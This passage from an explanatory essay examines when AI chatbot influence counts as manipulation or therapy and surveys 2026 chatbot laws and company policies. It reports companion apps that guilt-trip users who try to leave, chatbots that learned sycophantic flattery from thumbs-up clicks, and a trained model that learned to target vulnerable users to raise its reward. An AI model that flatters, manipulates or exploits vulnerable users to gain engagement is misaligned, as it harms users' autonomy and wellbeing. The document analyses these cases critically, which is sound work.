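The streak is the hardest case. The same feature can help one user and manipulate another. Suppose a woman opens a language app just before midnight and does one easy exercise to save a 200-day count. She can see the count and knows the rule. If she set the streak up because she tends to skip practice, it is helping her as she intended. If she thinks she should be asleep and the exercise will teach her nothing, she is acting against her better judgement, and on Noggle's account the app has manipulated her.

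The accounts differ most sharply over companion apps that beg users not to leave. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots* describes one, Cute AI, which follows its plea with a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". This pressure is open, so it wouldn't count as manipulation if manipulation had to be hidden. That is a good reason to doubt that it has to be. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could say that the company's commercial motive is hidden, but plenty of users must have guessed it.

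The accidental flatterer, by contrast, applies no pressure and users enjoy it, but they can't see that other people's clicks helped to shape its tone. An account of manipulation based on pressure would not cover this case.

Accidental flattery doesn't fit well with the earlier working definition of manipulation as shaping people towards someone else's goals, because the flattery may not be anyone's goal. It helps to ask what sustains the influence and whether it would continue if it began to harm the person. A clinic that tests urine will find out if its vouchers stop working, but a company that counts only thumbs-up clicks could keep flattering people long after the flattery began to harm them.

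This question can't replace the rest of the definition. A doctor who lies for a patient's own good, and would stop if the lie did harm, is still manipulating the patient. The person must also be able to know about the method and refuse it.

### Can there be manipulation without intent?

People seem able to manipulate each other without meaning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who don't pay her enough attention. The presents look like an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron argues that wanting something from another person and being reckless about how you get it can be enough for manipulation. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious plan can deny that Joan is manipulative, but that answer is less convincing for young children,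 who can be quite manipulative before they are capable of complicated intentions.

An algorithm might try many notifications and keep the ones that bring people back, including some we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense, or call its influence "manipulation-like". *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* doesn't require intention, only that the influence isn't accidental.

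*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that we can attribute intent to an AI system from what its designers wanted or what the product is for. We can also ask what harm the designers should have foreseen, as we do in cases of negligence. For example, a driver who hits someone while reading messages didn't intend to, but we still hold the driver responsible. The harm from a chatbot or feed may look trivial on any one evening, when the user has only put off a chore, but it can add up over years.

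Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we usually apply to people. He defines a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under better, "semi-ideal" conditions. This definition avoids the question of intent, but someone has to work out what people would choose under those conditions, and people may disagree.

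The training experiments show why the definition of manipulation shouldn't require human intent. Nobody told Williams and colleagues' model to single out vulnerable users, but it didn't do so by accident. It learned to because doing so raised its training signal.

Whether anyone planned the flattery makes little difference to the person receiving it. Intent matters more for assigning blame, and it can change over time. A company may not know at first why a new version of its assistant is popular. If its staff then find that flattery is bringing people back, and keep it for that reason, they are using it intentionally, however it arose.

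### Does it help to tell people?

Manipulation is not always hidden, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, doubts that companies could end it just by explaining what they do. According to 404 Media, its researchers Ruchika Joshi, Adinawa Adjagbodjou and Michal Luria catalogued 37 manipulative design patterns that can occur in chatbots, and concluded that these can influence even users who know they are talking to a machine. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* cites a 2021 study of manipulative designs whose title quotes one user as saying "I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it".

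The experiments support the same conclusion as the catalogue and the quotation, which can't show how strong the influence is. Labelling advice as coming from an AI didn't reduce the effect of flattery in Cheng and colleagues' study. Hinting at "one more thing" kept people in the chat longest, although people who read such an exchange recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye.

What the company discloses matters. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may not know a system is operating, or may know that but not how it was trained or makes decisions. Users who are told only that they are talking to an AI don't learn why it is being so nice to them. They would learn much more if the company said, "We chose this wording because it makes people stay longer." Even then, they might need a way to turn it off. None of the chatbot trials described earlier told users which of their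 behaviours the chatbot was rewarding, so we don't know how they would react. Ekman, Krasner and Ullmann's laboratory study suggests that they might cooperate or resist.

A notice can also steer people. 404 Media reports that OpenAI introduced a pop-up suggesting a break during long conversations, with two options, "keep chatting" and "this was helpful". It had no button for users who wanted to stop for some other reason or who found the reminder unhelpful.

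A more useful test may be whether an influence would still work if people fully understood it. Vouchers would, because patients have to know about a reward to work towards it. A companion app's plea would probably be weaker if users knew that the app pleads with everyone. If an influence depends on people not understanding it, that is a strong sign of manipulation. Passing the test doesn't rule manipulation out, because disclosure removes deception but may do little about pressure or craving. A gambler, for example, can know the odds on a slot machine and keep playing.

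Researchers can't settle the matter just by asking users whether they noticed. Users may be wrong about how a system works, and the question may prompt them to say the system changed them.

### Consent to wanting something different

Consent is harder to judge when a treatment is meant to change what people want. A patient may enter a voucher programme hoping to stop wanting cocaine. If it works, the patient will judge the result with desires the treatment has changed. Bob, the imaginary user who came to love conspiracy theories, would also approve of how he had changed, so approval afterwards doesn't show that the influence was therapy rather than manipulation.

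Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and having the system take the answer into account. A company could also ask users afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Asking both questions is more useful because the answers can disagree. Bob's case would have failed the first test and passed the second, which would be a reason to investigate. The company would have a conflict of interest if users asked for less of its product.

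Advance consent can justify influence that would otherwise look manipulative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Many people would think he was right, all things considered, but it would have been better if he had found an honest way to help. Renzo objects that even a well-meaning manipulator like Irving imposes a goal on someone who should be free to choose whether and how to pursue it. This objection would be much weaker if Tonya had asked Irving beforehand to talk her out of going back by almost any means. The same goes for a user who asks a chatbot to be stern whenever they want to message a former partner.

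Someone who asks a chatbot for help with exercise has agreed to become keener on exercise, but not to become less satisfied with their friends, which happened to some extent with the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. Consent should cover the kind of change the treatment is likely to cause, including side effects its designers know about.

People also need to be able to change their minds after agreeing, so professional codes include a right to withdraw. That right is worth less if the treatment makes people less willing to use it. A patient who no longer wants cocaine can still leave the clinic easily, but a user who has come to depend on an AI companion for comfort may find it much harder to close the account. Their continued use is then poor evidence that they still agree.

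### When the counsellor has a stake in the outcome

Counsellors face a similar problem in motivational interviewing, a method William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for people who are in two minds about changing, such as a drinker who wants to cut down but enjoys the pub. The counsellor brings out the client's own reasons for changing by asking questions rather than arguing. The counsellor then reflects those reasons back and explores them, giving less attention to the reasons for staying the same. This is close to the pattern Truax found in Rogers's sessions, but here the counsellor does it on purpose.

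The counsellor chooses which of the client's reasons to repeat back, so a client with equally good reasons on both sides could end up with a lopsided view of them. This can happen even though the reasons are real and the client's own, which makes the method easy to defend against a charge of trickery. In their textbook, *Motivational Interviewing*, Miller and Rollnick advise that the more a counsellor personally stands to gain from one choice, the less appropriate it is to steer the client towards it. They say counsellors shouldn't steer at all if their own interests may conflict with the client's, or if they have both a personal stake and power over the client. For some decisions, such as whether to donate a kidney, the counsellor may need to stay neutral and give both sides equal attention.

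The same limit would suit a commercial chatbot. Its maker has little stake in whether a particular user quits smoking, so the chatbot could reasonably encourage a smoker who has asked for help. The maker does gain if users renew their subscriptions or spend longer in the app, so the chatbot should stay neutral there. Suppose a user writes, "I think I rely on you too much, but you're easier to talk to than my sister." A chatbot that replies only to the second half is steering the user, even if the reply is kind. Developers could test for this by sending the chatbot hundreds of such messages and counting how often it responds to each half.

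## Laws and company rules for chatbots that reward their users

Miller and Rollnick's rule depends on counsellors restraining themselves, but in 2026 several US states set legal limits on how chatbots may influence children. Oregon took the wording of its limits from behaviour analysis.

### Oregon's ban on purposeful rewards

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the operator of an AI companion knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from using a system of rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time the user spends with it.

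The words "or otherwise" matter more than the reference to variable schedules. They also cover a chatbot that praises every message, so nobody has to prove that chatbots reward users unpredictably, as slot machines do.

The purpose test could be a bigger obstacle. If a company trained a companion chatbot on thumbs-up clicks, it might learn to flatter lonely teenagers, much as Williams and colleagues' model learned to single out vulnerable users. The company could argue that the flattery had no purpose because nobody planned it. The statute doesn't specify whose purpose counts, so a court might consider what the training signal rewarded, or only what the staff wanted. A purpose would be much easier to prove if staff had noticed that flattery brought teenagers back and kept it for that reason.

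The same test could also cover good coaching. An app that congratulates a shy 15-year-old for each conversation they start at school is giving affirmations to reinforce behaviour, as a therapist might, and the clause has no exception for behaviour that the user wants to build. A judge might read "reinforcing behavior" as meaning use of the app, but the clause mentions time spent separately, which counts against that reading. The word "system" may allow an occasional "well done". Under the earlier working definition of therapy, this is nearly backwards, because the law could restrict a planned reward that the user has agreed to and miss an accidental one that nobody is checking.

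The law covers only systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. It exempts software that operates solely for education, business or the care of patients in a facility. A maths tutor such as Khanmigo is therefore probably exempt, but a therapy chatbot on a teenager's own phone may not be, because the exemption for patient care applies only in a facility.

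Under a separate clause, when a minor wants to end a conversation, cut down use or delete the account, the companion must not respond with unsolicited distress or loneliness, or otherwise try to arouse guilt or sympathy. This would cover the guilt-inducing reply in the farewell experiments. It probably wouldn't cover the most effective tactic, the hint of "one more thing", because that doesn't appeal to guilt or sympathy. A lawyer challenging the hint would have to argue that it was part of a system of rewards.

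People who suffer a financial loss or other injury can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and ask the court to stop the practice. But to prove a purpose, a family would probably need the company's internal records showing how it trained the companion and why it released that version.

### How California changed its wording

California had considered a similar ban a year earlier. A March 2025 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". These phrases are close to plain-English descriptions of variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules. The draft covered adults as well as children and had no purpose test. Its wording on unpredictable rewards would not have covered a companion chatbot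 that praised every message, but the same sentence would also have barred companions from encouraging more use.

The law that took effect in January 2026 does not include the clause. It requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who mention suicide. Users known to be minors must also get a reminder every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

California passed another chatbot law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). Most of its requirements take effect on 1 July 2027.

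The bill's treatment of sycophancy changed during the summer. The June version would have banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Companion chatbots* (2026). A reply counted as sycophantic if it validated the user's wishes for the primary purpose *or effect* of optimising engagement, and as excessively so if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. The final text, published by CalMatters (2026), instead requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

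The final wording is easier to apply. An investigator can read a transcript and judge whether the praise was out of proportion, without finding out why the company allowed it or how it affected the child. The wording covers accidental flattery and still allows a coach's accurate praise. However, it misses sycophancy that doesn't involve praise. For example, if a girl writes that all her friends secretly hate her, the chatbot might agree by answering, "It does sound that way." The earlier definition might have covered that reply. Other parts of the final law could still help, such as the ban on encouraging children to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

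SB 1119 also limits single sessions to one hour and total use of an operator's companion chatbots to two hours a day by default. Push notifications and memory of past conversations are off by default, with some exceptions for memory when users are 16 or over. Only a parent with a linked account can change the defaults.

Under the law, a companion chatbot must not try to diagnose or treat a child's health problems unless it was built for that purpose and the US Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a medical device. A general-purpose chatbot that started a course of treatment for a child's anxiety would break this rule even if the treatment worked. But the rule depends on the product's legal status, and a regulated product could still reward a child for coming back too often.

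### Washington, New York and Congress

Washington's law, like Oregon's, takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill, the Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, including excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, a law firm's summary of the enacted version, also lists simulating distress and prompting users to return for emotional support.

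New York went further. The final text of the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) bars outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The January version would have barred flattery or sycophancy only where a chatbot put it above the user's safety. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October, and ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

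| State | What operators must prevent with minors | Purpose needed? | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Systems of rewards or affirmations | Yes | People who suffer a loss or injury |
| Washington | Excessive praise | Yes, in the earlier bill text | Users, under consumer protection law |
| California | Praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | No | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm |
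| New York | Flattery or sycophancy | No | The attorney general |

Other parts of the New York law may do more to prevent shaping than the ban on flattery. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a summary of the bill text, lists a ban on using personal information that the chatbot acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Shaping someone's behaviour over several weeks requires knowing which step they reached last time, so this ban would make it difficult for a chatbot to draw a child gradually into confiding, or to help a child gradually overcome a fear of dogs. The law also bars chatbots from implying a professional relationship with a child, so one could not present itself as a coach. Because these rules restrict both good and bad influence, New York has largely avoided having to distinguish between them.

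Many other states have also considered chatbot bills. In *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) counted 98 bills across 34 states. They also listed three federal bills, one that the House of Representatives had passed and two that had cleared Senate committees. None of the three had become law, and in late October the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

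### Europe's line between therapy and manipulation

The European Union's AI Act covers adults as well as children. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

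Recital 29, which helps courts to interpret the ban, comes closer than any of the state laws to stating a general difference between therapy and manipulation. Under the recital, the ban should not affect medical practices, such as psychological treatment of a mental illness, that follow the law and medical standards, including explicit consent. A clinic that uses rewards to treat addiction would therefore be protected if patients had agreed to the treatment and it met professional standards. A companion app wouldn't qualify just by calling itself therapeutic or having users click "I agree", because neither would make it medical treatment.

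Many products are neither medical treatment nor harmful enough to be banned, so the act would leave most everyday nudging alone. A wellbeing app with badges and streaks doesn't need the recital's protection unless it impairs users' decisions and is likely to harm them significantly. Keeping someone in a chat for an extra minute wouldn't normally count as significant harm, even if it was clearly manipulative.

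The act is less clear about flattery that nobody planned. Under Recital 29, a company need not have intended the harm, and Article 5 refers to a technique's effect as well as its aim. But the technique must be subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully" manipulative. A company could argue that flattery a chatbot learned from users' thumbs-up clicks was none of these. Regulators could reply that flattery is deceptive when it gives people a false view of their own work.

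### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Company policies can apply to adults and to influence that is too mild for the law to cover. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared more about whether people did what they came to ChatGPT to do than about how long they stayed or how much they clicked. It also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In October 2025, it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then over a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

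Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the assistant should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve should get help that teaches them. This standard is close to judging influence by the user's chosen goals, but Claude must work out what the user would endorse.

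Outsiders can check how the chatbots behave. Researchers studied companion apps' farewells without the companies' help, using a language model to play the user. Others could test ChatGPT and Claude the same way, for instance by having simulated users ask for reassurance every day for a month and checking whether the replies encouraged them to seek it elsewhere. They would need to repeat the tests after each update.

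Promises about training and product decisions are much harder to check. For example, outsiders can't see how much weight OpenAI gives to return visits when it chooses which version to release. The withdrawn GPT-4o update raised this question. To show that engagement doesn't decide which version it releases, OpenAI could publish the measures it used for each launch and say whether it had ever chosen a version that people used more but that scored worse on measures of reliance. Anthropic could let outsiders repeat Sharma and colleagues' test of whether its reward model favours answers that take over the user's judgement.

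California's law will give independent auditors access to some internal documents. The first audits are due by 2029, or before launch for companion chatbots released after that. Audits must then be repeated every two years. They cover compliance with the rules on children, so they won't check a company's promises to adults. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, which could leave out many small companion apps. The public will get only a high-level summary.

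### Objections from industry and civil liberties groups

Businesses mainly objected that the laws would restrict useful products. *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), a May memo from the Business Council, a New York employers' group, warned that the state's bill would cover educational and general-purpose tools and effectively ban minors from using them. The objection has some force, because tutoring and coaching tools could fall under California's and Washington's definitions, according to *The Rest of the West* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection. Washington exempts narrow educational tools only if they don't offer open-ended companionship.

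OpenAI supported California's SB 1119, but a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version unless lawmakers amended it. Even so, the Chamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill "an important step in the right direction". The final law is milder than the June version. It requires less frequent audits, no longer lets families seek punitive damages, and allows lawsuits over emotional harm only if the distress is serious.

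A more general complaint is that the rules are vague. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* that terms such as "excessive praise" would leave companies guessing how to comply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that New York's law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot cold to every teenager. That could do harm, since the people in the steering trial who used the coldest chatbot were the most likely to feel worse after saying goodbye to it.

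Age checks raise a privacy problem. A company can't treat minors differently without some idea of which users are minors, and the Reason Foundation expected companies either to collect too much personal data or to restrict everyone. New York requires operators to offer at least one way to check age that doesn't rely on government identification or lets the user stay anonymous, and to delete the data afterwards. This reduces the privacy risk, but adults who don't want to prove their age will still get the children's version.

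Courts may also have to decide whether a rule about what a chatbot can say to a child restricts free speech. In November 2026 Hochul vetoed a separate bill that would have required AI services to warn users about inaccurate answers. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she thought it covered artistic and expressive content too broadly and might be unconstitutional. Yet she had signed the ban on flattering children less than a month earlier. That ban controls content more directly than a warning does, but it applies to fewer people and is justified as a way to protect children.

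### Which measures have evidence behind them?

The ban on emotional pressure when users try to leave has the best support. Randomised experiments showed that guilt and pleading make people stay longer, so removing them should make it easier to leave. Limits on flattery also have reasonable support from Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of sycophantic and neutral chatbots. But these studies recruited adults, while the state rules on flattery and emotional pressure protect children. The studies also compared chatbots that behaved differently rather than testing laws, and a law could fail because companies ignore it or switch to a tactic it doesn't mention.

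The evidence for turning memory off by default is weaker, since memory made little difference in the steering trial. Companies might use much more detailed memory than that trial did, so the default could still be a sensible precaution. Notices that the chatbot isn't human may correct a child who thinks it is, but Cheng and colleagues' results suggest they won't stop flattery from working.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of whether break reminders change how people use chatbots. OpenAI introduced reminders without releasing results. The three-hour interval in Oregon's law has no obvious basis in research either. If each conversation counts separately, a boy who talks to a companion chatbot for 40 minutes five times a day would never see a reminder, despite spending more than three hours with it. His use would exceed California's two-hour daily limit.

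Evidence on time limits comes from other technologies, and it is mixed. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some American adults a tool for setting daily limits on their phone apps, which cut their use of social media and other tempting apps by about 16%. Those adults chose their limits, whereas California's apply to children automatically. China's 2019 rules are a closer comparison, because they limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed billions of hours of play and found no fall in heavy gaming afterwards. Their data couldn't separate children from adults, so the rules may have affected children without changing the overall figures. Children may also have borrowed an adult's account, which could happen in California too.

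The new laws could provide better evidence. From January 2027, minors who use companion chatbots will get reminders every hour in Washington and at least every three hours in neighbouring Oregon. If companies released anonymous figures on how long minors in each state use the chatbots, researchers could compare the two, though they would have to allow for other differences between the states. FPF expects that some companies may adopt the strictest rule everywhere for simplicity, and their users in both states would then get reminders equally often, leaving researchers nothing to compare at those companies.
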